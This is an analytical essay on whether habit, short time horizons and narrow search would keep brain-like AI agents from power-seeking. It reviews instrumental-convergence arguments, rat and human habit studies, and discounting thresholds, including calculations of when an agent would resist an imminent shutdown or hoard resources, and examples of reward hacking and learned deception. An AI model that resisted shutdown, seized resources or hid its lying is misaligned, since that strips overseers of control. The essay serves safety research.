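# Habits, short horizons and limited search as limits on power-seeking in brain-like agents

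## Why a capable planner might seek power, and what it must be able to do first

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as resources, survival and influence, would be useful for many different final goals. AI safety researchers often cite it as a reason to expect power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including by avoiding shutdown. An AI could seek power in this sense even if nobody gave it a goal that mentions power.

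The agent in this argument plans well, working out where its actions lead and choosing accordingly. People do this only some of the time. They act largely from habit, look only a short way ahead, and consider few of the options open to them. Some researchers expect future AI to work much as the brain does, and such an AI might have the same limits. Would those limits keep it from seeking power? Would they last once it had more time to think, more computing power or the means to improve itself?

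### Why different goals lead to the same means

Money is an everyday example of something useful for many different goals. Savings would help both someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to open a bakery, and neither can succeed if they die next week. A stranger who didn't know which person had which goal could still predict that both would try to save.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In a March 2008 conference talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets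 this happen scores very low by its own standard, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with chess as they help with almost everything, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts on the way. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) later restated the shutdown argument in simpler form.

Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why the machine's design should make no difference. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off even by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that is safe from such losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable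 it thinks that outcome is. Competitors have a reason to find an agent's inconsistencies and profit from them. An AI able to rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to remove its inconsistencies first, as long as doing so did not take too many resources.

Omohundro's argument depends heavily on his definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A machine that fits this definition already chooses actions by their consequences. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, objects that an ordinary chess program does this only on the board. It searches over chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside the game, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider stopping someone from unplugging it. The objection is fair for a chess program but much weaker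 against an agent whose options include anything it can think of.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave instrumental convergence its name and a more careful statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent a use for more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use spare resources to keep recounting them, provided that the recounting didn't interfere with anything it cared about.

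Bostrom also qualified the thesis in ways that later summaries tend to omit. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or that faces equally powerful rivals. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit inconsistencies in its beliefs has no strong reason to remove them all, and it saves effort by leaving them. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive". Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with the rest of their lives, and nobody would call that a drive. Hunger affects people even when they are not thinking about food, whereas avoiding trouble can motivate them to file a tax return only if they have some understanding of what happens otherwise. Bostrom accordingly held that an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows, and he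 wrote mainly about agents far more intelligent than any human.

### An agent built like a brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, works on a less abstract kind of agent. He uses "brain-like agent" to mean an AI that learns a model of the world and uses learned values to choose among thoughts and plans, as he thinks the human brain does. Engineers would call this "actor-critic", "model-based" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to do what brings reward. An actor proposes what to do or think next, a critic estimates how good that would be, and the learned model of the world supplies predictions.

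Byrnes presents his account of the brain as his hypothesis, not settled neuroscience. In this account, a decision begins when the cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym", based on what the person perceives and knows. Learned predictors then estimate what the thought will probably lead to, such as a sweet taste or crying. Mostly inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger to rate the thought as good or bad. A thought rated good stays and starts to move muscles, while one rated bad is replaced by another, such as "what if I went to the café instead?" Over a lifetime, feedback from the inborn circuits trains both the thoughts that come up and the predictors that assess them. Evolution produced the reward in people, but programmers would have to write it for an AI.

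Nobody has yet built a full agent of this kind, so Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), reasons from what one would have to accomplish. Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it for years, or invents a new branch of science, without human help. Random actions would practically never achieve that, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. The first is imitation of skilled people, which he thinks is the source of nearly all the abilities of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. (Readers of the essay disputed this, since developers now train those models with more and more reinforcement learning.) The second is consequentialist search, in which the agent predicts the results of possible actions and keeps the actions whose results it prefers.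 Brains cannot imitate in the way a language model does. The model can output the word it predicts, but a person who predicts what a friend will say still has to work out how to move their own larynx to say it. A brain-like agent would therefore owe its abilities to search.

Byrnes argues that this kind of search is ruthless by default because it keeps whatever works. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes making the human's happiness as probable as possible, with drugs if necessary, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learning and planning systems in the 2010s and earlier, and the many recorded cases in which a program earned its reward in a way its designers didn't want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes one such case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Designers wanted a system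 to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the red brick's height, but it learned to tip the red brick up instead of stacking it. Such cases are good evidence that search finds shortcuts, but not that it leads to power-seeking. Byrnes also needs instrumental convergence to reach that conclusion.

Some commenters on the essay asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes conceded a third, conventional programming, but does not expect it to lead to superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that a planner maximises an internal score over concepts it has learned, and that this score could in principle be tied to promise-keeping or prudence. But the same commenter noted that a long enough search may find plans that score very high on "prudence" without being prudent.

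People are the obvious counterexample, because their brains run on the same kind of search and they are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them, rather than to any limit on how they plan. But in a reply beneath the essay that is evidently his, he grants that humans are also not strategic enough about the long term to be very effective ruthless consequentialists. He does not expect that limit to protect anyone from the AI he has in mind.

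### Power can be useful and still go unpursued

Suppose that power really would help with almost any goal. It does not follow that agents will go after it. Bostrom's statement of the thesis runs the two ideas together, and Thorstad pulls them apart into claims of increasing strength:

- *Goal Realization*: several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
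- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Nearly everyone pursues some money, far fewer people pursue it in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe from instrumental convergence needs to show that an AI would go as far as that last group. Thorstad finds that the usual arguments, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, support a weaker claim.

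Thorstad argues that an agent may see that power would be useful and still not seek it, because it wants other things more. He mentions but sets aside a separate doubt about whether AI agents have goals and optimise them at all. Habit and limited search belong with that doubt. An agent with no scruples and a great deal to gain from more power might still not pursue it, because it does what it usually does in that situation or because the idea never occurs to it.

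### What has to be in place first

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI before it "goes rogue". By this he means that it seeks power in harmful and unintended ways, in the standard case as a step towards something else it wants. An earlier version of the list, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), has some of the better examples.

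The AI must first be able to plan, which means searching over plans, choosing between them by some criterion and carrying one out. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects, and people often act without planning even though they can. The AI must also carry out its plans coherently, since it gains nothing from a plan it abandons. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't.

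The search must also include plans for gaining power. The agent has to know enough about the world to see how it could get power and what power would do for it, and even then it may not think of such a plan. Carlsmith separates two ways this can happen. Someone asked to fetch a coffee does not consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and their motives would lead them to reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though the robbery would be profitable and the sociopath would gladly do it. Only an oversight prevents the robbery, and Carlsmith is uneasy about relying on oversights of this kind, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent AI making "ongoing mistakes".

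The last relevant requirement is a long enough horizon. At least some of the agent's goals must concern results in the world that are far enough in the future for it to gain power first and then use it. Seizing power won't help an agent deliver coffee in five minutes if seizing it takes longer than that.

Even an agent that meets all these conditions will go rogue only if doing so seems better overall than its alternatives. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. These motives and circumstances are separate from how well she plans.

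The three limits on a brain-like agent affect different items on the list. A habit is a stored response that a situation triggers without the agent working out its results again. An agent's time horizon is how far into the future it cares about results. Limited search means that the agent considers only some of the possible plans and follows each one only a limited number of steps ahead, called the planning depth.

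| What the agent needs | Which limit would block it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | None of the three | A brain-like agent can plan, however seldom or briefly it does so |
| Behaviour driven by planning | Habit | A stored response comes out before any plan does |
| Coherence in execution | Habit | An old response takes over halfway through the plan |
| A search that includes plans for power | Limited search | The plan never comes up, or its benefit lies more steps ahead than the agent looks |
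| A long enough horizon | Short time horizon | Power would pay off only after the period the agent cares about |

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent plans, while time horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. A young worker may care a great deal about retirement but never think through the steps that lead to a pension, and could miss a useful plan for gaining power in the same way. A chess engine may look twenty moves ahead but assign no value to anything after the game, so it would have no reason to follow a plan for gaining power whose benefits came next year.

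Each item is necessary, so an agent cannot engage in planned power-seeking while any one of them is missing. This limit can be temporary, since an agent that acts from habit in the morning may plan in the afternoon. The list also leaves out agents that come to value power for its own sake because reward has so often followed it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but treats it as a different argument.

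He expects AI systems to meet most of these conditions by default, because developers are trying to build assistants and employees that can carry out a week-long project or run a company. Such work requires planning and follow-through. In early 2025 he thought existing AI agents already met several of the conditions, at least weakly. He was less sure about the conditions on search and time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future, though a goal like "help this company grow over the next five years" already requires some patience. He also thinks people could probably get a lot of useful work out of AIs that fail one or more of the conditions.

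One position is that a brain-like agent will often lack at least one of the abilities that seeking power requires, and so will not pursue power that would have served its goals. People are the usual example, since nearly all of them could use more money and influence but spend most of their days on other things.

The opposing position is that habit, short horizons and narrow search come mostly from too little thinking, and that more time, computing power and self-improvement would overcome them. An agent able to run a company or found a new field of science must already plan far ahead and consider many options, so these limits would be weakest in the agents people have most reason to fear.

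## How habits take the place of planning

Whether more thinking would free an agent from its habits depends on what a habit is and what causes it to control behavior. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied both questions, mostly in rats and later in people. They contrast habit with planning, also called goal-directed control, and much of their theory uses mathematics from reinforcement learning.

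### Three rules for choosing an action

In the standard experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. At each point the rat is in some situation, or state, $s$, and can take some action $a$. To choose well, it needs to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the reward it can eventually expect if it takes that action and makes the best choices afterwards.

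A planner works this out from a model of the box. The model consists of $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s)$, the worth of each final outcome. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, write the calculation as

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

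where the value of a final state is simply $R(s)$. To value an action, the planner considers each state it might lead to, finds the best action available there, and averages the results by how probable each state is. It values those later actions in the same way until it reaches the end. For the rat, pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, going to the tray leads to eating, and eating is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1 too. The trouble is that the number of branches grows very fast. With three options at each step there are nine paths after two steps and 59,049 after ten.

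An agent can avoid this work by remembering how well each action has turned out. It stores one number for each action in each state, the cached value, and corrects the number after every try. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, use the standard rule:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

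The reward the agent has just received is $r$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. The error $\delta$ measures how much better or worse things look than the agent expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that error the agent adds to its estimate.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 1 and every value starts at 0. The first pellet, worth 1, raises the value of going to the tray to 0.1 and leaves the lever's value at 0. On the second trial, pressing the lever brings the rat to a state now worth 0.1, so the lever's value rises to 0.01. Learning is slow because value spreads back from the food one step at a time, but the rat can choose quickly because it only compares stored values.

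Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, doubt that habits involve values at all. They describe a model by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig in which a habit is a tendency to repeat whatever the agent has usually done in that situation. In symbols, the strength $H(s,a)$ of the habit changes like this:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha_H\,[c(a)-H(s,a)]$$

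Here $c(a)$ is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for all others. Each repetition strengthens the habit of taking that action and weakens all other habits. With $\alpha_H$ at 0.1, ten presses in a row raise the strength of the pressing habit from 0 to about 0.65, whether or not any food arrives.

This rule can't explain why the rat pressed the lever in the first place, so the model also needs a goal-directed system that does respond to reward. The habit system counts all past actions, including those chosen by the goal-directed system, so an action that the agent often chooses for good reasons eventually becomes a habit. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent that was rewarded half the time for action A and never for action B, until the reward probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favouring A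 until long afterwards, when the agent had been choosing B more consistently.

### The devaluation test

To find out whether a rat is planning, experimenters train it and then make the food pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. Then they return it to the box and count its lever presses. They deliver no pellets during the test, so the rat can't learn from pressing the lever how much it now likes them.

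The value of eating has fallen from 1 to 0, so a rat that plans will get a value of 0 for pressing the next time it calculates it. A cached value doesn't change, because it contains no information about which food the rat was working for. A value-free habit doesn't change either.

Daw and colleagues recount that a moderately trained rat presses a lever much less for food it no longer wants, while a heavily trained rat keeps pressing. Brain damage can impair either habit or planning while sparing the other. Rats whose dorsolateral striatum (a region deep in the brain) is damaged or short of dopamine learn the task fairly normally, but they still press less for unwanted food however long they train. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep pressing for unwanted food even after only moderate training.

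Long training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to changes in the foods' value even after extensive practice. Going to the food tray, which comes just before eating, also seems to stay sensitive, though there is less evidence for this.

| Rule | What the agent stores | Just after the food loses its appeal | After pressing has led to unwanted food many times |
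|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What leads to what, and how good each outcome is | Stops pressing | Still doesn't press |
| Cached value | One number per action | Keeps pressing | Presses less as the number falls |
| Value-free habit | How regularly it has taken each action | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing until another process makes it act differently |

The usual test shows that the rat isn't planning, but not which of the other two rules it follows. Miller and colleagues give reasons to prefer the value-free one. Brain imaging finds planning and cached values in largely overlapping circuits, but damage to specific regions separates habits from goal-directed behaviour quite cleanly. Many researchers also believe that bursts of dopamine carry the error $\delta$. If they do, and habits are cached values, people with Parkinson's disease should be especially bad at forming habits, because they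 lose many dopamine neurons. Yet they learn habits relatively normally. Miller and colleagues suggest that planning and cached values belong to a single goal-directed system and that habit is a separate mechanism. They also admit that the rival theories are hard to compare because they mostly address different experiments.

An agent that acts on cached values tends to repeat whatever has been rewarded, which may include power-seeking actions such as gathering resources. A value-free habit does not favor rewarded actions, and offering the agent a larger reward for doing something else would not weaken it directly. The habit would weaken only after planning or some other process had made the agent act differently many times.

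### What puts a habit in charge

If the brain can both plan and act from habit, something has to settle which of them controls behaviour. Daw and colleagues propose that for each action the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{planned estimate} & \text{if }\mathrm{Var}_{\text{plan}}(s,a)<\mathrm{Var}_{\text{cache}}(s,a)\\ \text{cached estimate} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

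The variance measures how much the true value might plausibly differ from the estimate. Early in training a planner has the advantage, because anything it learns about one part of the box immediately improves its estimates everywhere, while cached values need many more trials to become reliable. But a real brain can't search every branch, so Daw and colleagues assume that each further step of search adds some noise to the planner's estimates. With enough practice, the cached value of an action several steps from the reward becomes more reliable than the planner's estimate, and habit takes over.

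The simulations also reproduce the exceptions. Going to the tray takes less search than pressing the lever, so the planner's estimate of its value stays accurate. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which reduces the accuracy of cached values more than that of the planner's estimates. The simulations were meant to match only the general pattern of the data, not the exact numbers.

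Their rule also gives reasons to expect both habit and planning in an agent that might seek power. It favours habit because power usually pays off after many steps, where planning is noisiest. But an agent has little experience of its first real chance at power, so the rule favours planning there.

Keramati and colleagues start from time instead. They assume that planning gives the right answer but is slow, and that the agent could have been earning rewards from quick habitual actions while it was thinking. It should therefore plan only when

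$$\mathrm{VPI}(s,a)>\bar{R}\,\tau$$

VPI, the "value of perfect information", is how much the agent expects to gain from knowing exactly what the action is worth. $\bar{R}$ is the average reward it has been earning per unit of time, and $\tau$ is how long the thinking takes.

Information is worth something only if it might change the choice. Suppose an agent's habitual estimates are 5 for the left path and 4 for the right, but there is a 30% chance that the right path is really worth 6. Otherwise, the right path is worth no more than 5. Finding out would gain the agent 1 in 30% of cases, so the information is worth 0.3. If the agent earns 6 units of reward a minute and needs two seconds to think, it gives up 0.2 units by thinking, so it should plan. After more practice, it may put the chance at only 10%. The information is then worth only 0.1, so the agent should act from habit.

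The rule explains why rats with two equally good options keep planning, since their estimates for the two never clearly differ. It also fits the old observation that rats in a maze pause at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, but do so much less after long training. The rule also implies that an agent doing well loses more by stopping to think, and that planning becomes more common as thinking gets faster.

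The agent in this model decides whether to deliberate based only on the uncertainty in its habits. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong when new information reaches only the planner, as when someone gives a person verbal instructions. The uncertainty in the habits does not change, so the new information does not prompt the agent to deliberate. An AI built this way might carry on with its routine even after being told of an easy way to gain power.

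Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, object that working out the value of information is itself a demanding calculation, so an agent that does it to decide whether to plan saves little effort. They suggest that the brain instead learns from experience how much reward planning and habit have each brought in a given kind of task, and subtracts a fixed amount from planning's value to account for the effort.

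### Habits in people

Much of the evidence about people comes from the "two-step task". In one version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's planet the rest of the time. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

Habit and planning lead to different choices after a spaceship goes to its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who relies on cached values will pick the same spaceship again because it led to a reward, while a planner will switch to the other one because it is more likely to reach that planet. People do some of each, but the signs of planning almost disappear when they also have to hold numbers in memory. Children show hardly any signs of planning.

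Kool and colleagues found no reliable link between how much people planned and how much they won in the original task, among 197 participants. They designed a version in which people who planned more did win more, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 participants. They then told people before each trial whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. People planned more for the larger rewards in the new version, but not in the original task, where planning brought no advantage. People seem to weigh what planning would gain them in the task at hand, rather than planning more whenever the stakes are high. Kool and colleagues argue that neither uncertainty nor the value of information readily explains this result.

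These experiments compare planning with cached values, which may not be the same as habit. The most direct test is to replicate the rat experiments in people, and attempts to do so have mostly failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits by extra training. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals in response to signals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two training trials for each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students so, and watched whether they kept pressing the pedal for that side. The longer training produced no more habitual pressing than the short training.

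A similar experiment with loud noises also failed, as did one with rewards. The remaining two attempts repeated the only earlier study that had succeeded, in which people who trained for three days were more likely to keep working for a snack after eating their fill of it than people who trained for one day. Neither found the effect. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) studied a different test, in which the trained response starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. This test did not reveal habits either.

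One explanation is that people form habits but override them before they show in behaviour. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested this by giving people too little time to override them. Twenty-two participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Without time pressure, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so by the usual standard they had no habit.

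The participants then had to respond exactly on the last of four tones, and the symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before it. With less than about 0.3 seconds to respond, they could only guess. With roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the right one. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, the share of old responses was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 0.3 seconds, the gap was 7 points. Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials, and gave the old response even more often when rushed.

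Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two processes. Seeing the symbol prepares the habitual response almost at once, but doesn't trigger it. A slower, goal-directed process prepares the correct response, which replaces the habitual one if it is ready before the person moves. In their model, 20 days of practice made the habit more visible mainly by making it faster. The 20-day group needed no more time than the four-day group to produce the right answer, so the habit hadn't become harder to override.

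A newer study complicates this account. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of just under 30 people the same six days of training, then gave them different tests under time pressure. One group had to switch to a new response, as in Hardwick's experiment. Their rate of old responses fell by about 28 percentage points as the time allowed rose from under half a second to over a second. The other group had to withhold a response that earned a reward they no longer wanted. They did so about 83% of the time even when most rushed, and more time to prepare did not reduce their mistakes. Once the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to do nothing when hurried, time pressure did have an effect in this group, but a much smaller one than in the switching group.

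Some of what looks like habit in these tests may be forgetting. The participants' knowledge of which signal led to which reward fell from 93% to 79% over the week, and those who remembered less tended to make more mistakes. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) warns that if the experimenters don't make the reward unattractive enough, a person who still wants it will also appear to be acting out of habit.

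At least one recent experiment has produced habits in people, as measured by the standard test. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports training people through a phone game in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to the loss of the reward, as it does in rats. However, those who engaged more with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they practised more and received more rewards. An exploratory analysis also linked learning by cached values to goal-directed behaviour rather than habit, which fits the suggestion that habits are value-free.

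Outside the laboratory, habit looks far more common. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, separated starting an action by habit from carrying it out by habit, which earlier estimates had not done. They prompted 105 volunteers in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. In the 3,755 reports, 65% of actions were described as started by habit and 88% as carried out by habit, according to Particle.news' *Nearly 90% of Daily Actions Are Performed Automatically, Study Finds*. The study relied on people's own accounts and didn't test whether they would have stopped if the action had lost its point. They might well have, since 46% of all the actions were both habitual and in line with what the person intended, according to University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025).

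The laboratory and diary results are compatible. People do many things out of habit, but they can usually stop when they have a reason to and a little time to act on it.

### When a habit gets in the way of a new strategy

A habit can stop an agent from seeking power only when the agent acts on it instead of planning. This is most likely when an opportunity to gain power comes up during a familiar routine. Suppose an AI has answered thousands of similar requests, and one of them gives it access to a company's bank account. It may produce its usual answer and never consider what else the access would allow. An unfamiliar situation is less likely to trigger a habit. People also plan more when rewards are larger, at least when planning improves their results, so habits may be least likely to prevent power-seeking when the potential gain is large.

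Time pressure could make an agent act from habit even when the stakes are high. Hardwick and colleagues point out that habits may appear in emergencies, such as when a driver has to avoid a hazard with no time to think. An agent that learns only a second beforehand that someone will switch it off might react from habit, but with a week's notice it would have plenty of time to override the habit. The power-seeking that safety researchers worry about mostly looks more like the second case, since gaining influence or resources takes time.

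Habits can also serve a plan, though *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) observes that most researchers treat habits and goal-directed actions as competitors. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has joined into a single unit, or "chunk". In Miller and colleagues' summary, the goal-directed system picks the whole sequence when it is useful. A person who decides to go to the airport can plan the journey without planning each turn of the steering wheel. An AI with many practised routines could likewise combine them in a new order, for a purpose none of them had served before. Because the routines would leave it fewer decisions to make, it might also be able to plan further ahead.

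An agent that has started a chunk may finish the sequence even if the situation changes halfway through. A plan made of long, automatic routines is therefore more likely to go wrong in unexpected conditions, which could make an attempt to gain power fail without stopping the agent from trying.

Habit may also affect what an agent plans for. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris argued in 2015 that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Comparing the consequences of every possible goal would take far too long, so a person takes up one that has been rewarding before. They reported an experiment in which people chose goals this way without being told to. Someone who has always been praised for good marks may adopt the goal of coming top of the class without considering any other, and then find ingenious ways to study.

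Choosing goals by habit offers little protection against instrumental convergence. An agent whose goals are all habitual may never adopt "gain power" as a goal in its own right, but it still chooses its means by planning, and power is a useful means. If the agent habitually takes on difficult projects and is a capable planner, it would find that money and influence could help with each of them. Habitual goal selection might still keep its projects small enough that gaining a lot of power wouldn't be worth the effort.

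Planning can also change the habits themselves. Kool and colleagues describe Dyna, a design Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, in which an agent runs its model of the world between tasks and learns cached values from the imagined results as if they were real. Its habits can then improve without further experience. Something similar may happen in animals, since cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places repeat earlier firing patterns during rest and sleep. While idle, an agent like this could work out a way to gain influence, then later follow it from habit without planning.

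Byrnes and Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who also draws on neuroscience, have debated how far the division between planning and habit applies to the brain as a whole. Millidge holds that the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, learn without a model, and that the ability to plan lies in the prefrontal cortex. Byrnes calls the entire brain model-based because the basal ganglia work with a cortex that supplies the model. Millidge reserves "model-based" for a system that chooses actions by simulating where they would lead. Byrnes replied that this was a difference of terminology. Both think that people learn to simulate the future step by step, and that the brain has no built-in procedure for it.

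The habits of a brain-like agent could be much more sophisticated than a rat's if its learned values apply to thoughts, including abstract ones. Byrnes gives the example of learning from experience that using flashcards is a good idea, which is a general approach to studying rather than a response to one particular cue. An agent could learn in the same way to stop and look for a better plan whenever a task is hard. Practice would then make it plan more often, and an observer could infer little about how much it planned from how much of its behaviour came from habit.

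## How a short time horizon changes what is worth pursuing

An agent that stops to plan may still not seek power if it cares only about the near future. Gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. An impatient agent could plan far enough ahead to work out exactly what it would gain, and still decide that the benefit would come too late to justify the sacrifice.

### When gathering resources pays

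Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit of reward at every step from now on. It could instead spend $k$ steps gathering resources, earning nothing, and then earn $m$ units at every step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and no end date, the two choices are worth

$$\text{earn now}=1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\qquad\qquad\text{gather first}=\frac{\gamma^k m}{1-\gamma}$$

Gathering is the better choice when $\gamma^k m>1$.

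An agent can also have a short horizon because its task has an end date. If it doesn't discount at all but cares about nothing after step $H$, it gets $H$ by earning from the start and $m(H-k)$ by gathering first. Gathering then pays when $H>km/(m-1)$. For resources that triple the agent's income ($m=3$), the thresholds are:

| Steps spent gathering ($k$) | With no end date, gathering pays if $\gamma$ is above | With no discounting, gathering pays if the task lasts more than |
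|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.896 | 15 steps |
| 100 | 0.989 | 150 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9989 | 1,500 steps |

A discounting agent will wait longer for a bigger prize, but not in proportion to the prize's size. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent would spend up to 109 steps gathering power to triple its income, and up to 687 steps to multiply it by a thousand. For any wait, some prize is large enough to justify it. An end date is a stricter limit, because an agent that cares about nothing after step 100 has no use for power that takes 100 steps to gather, however great that power is.

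Avoiding shutdown can take much less patience. Suppose someone will switch the agent off at the end of the current step unless it uses that step to stop them. It would give up 1 unit of reward to gain $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is worthwhile for any $\gamma$ above 0.5. If the shutdown is 100 steps away and only an action taken now can prevent it, the threshold rises to about 0.967. A fairly impatient agent would therefore ignore a distant shutdown but resist an imminent one if it could do so quickly. Habit is most likely to control behaviour when the agent has little time to think, so habit and a short horizon might each prevent some resistance that the other would not.

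### How patient people are

No single discount factor describes people well. In a study published in 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won $15 and say how much they would want instead if they had to wait. The median answers were $20 for a month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years, which imply monthly discount factors of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98. To triple their income, a person with the first discount factor would spend at most about four months gathering resources, while a person with the last would spend up to nearly six years. The money was imaginary, and later studies have found very different rates, but people often seem more impatient about short delays than long ones.

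Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. People who discount the future this way can change their minds as the time to choose gets closer. They may sincerely plan to start saving next year, then spend the money when next year comes. A brain-like agent that discounted this way could keep planning to gather power and keep putting it off. It could also commit itself in advance, as people do when they arrange for part of each month's pay to go straight into a pension.

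### What the theorems about power-seeking assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked out mathematically when an agent that always chooses optimally would tend to seek power. They measure the power of a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

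$R$ is a goal, written as a reward for each state, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ under that goal. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in the state, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

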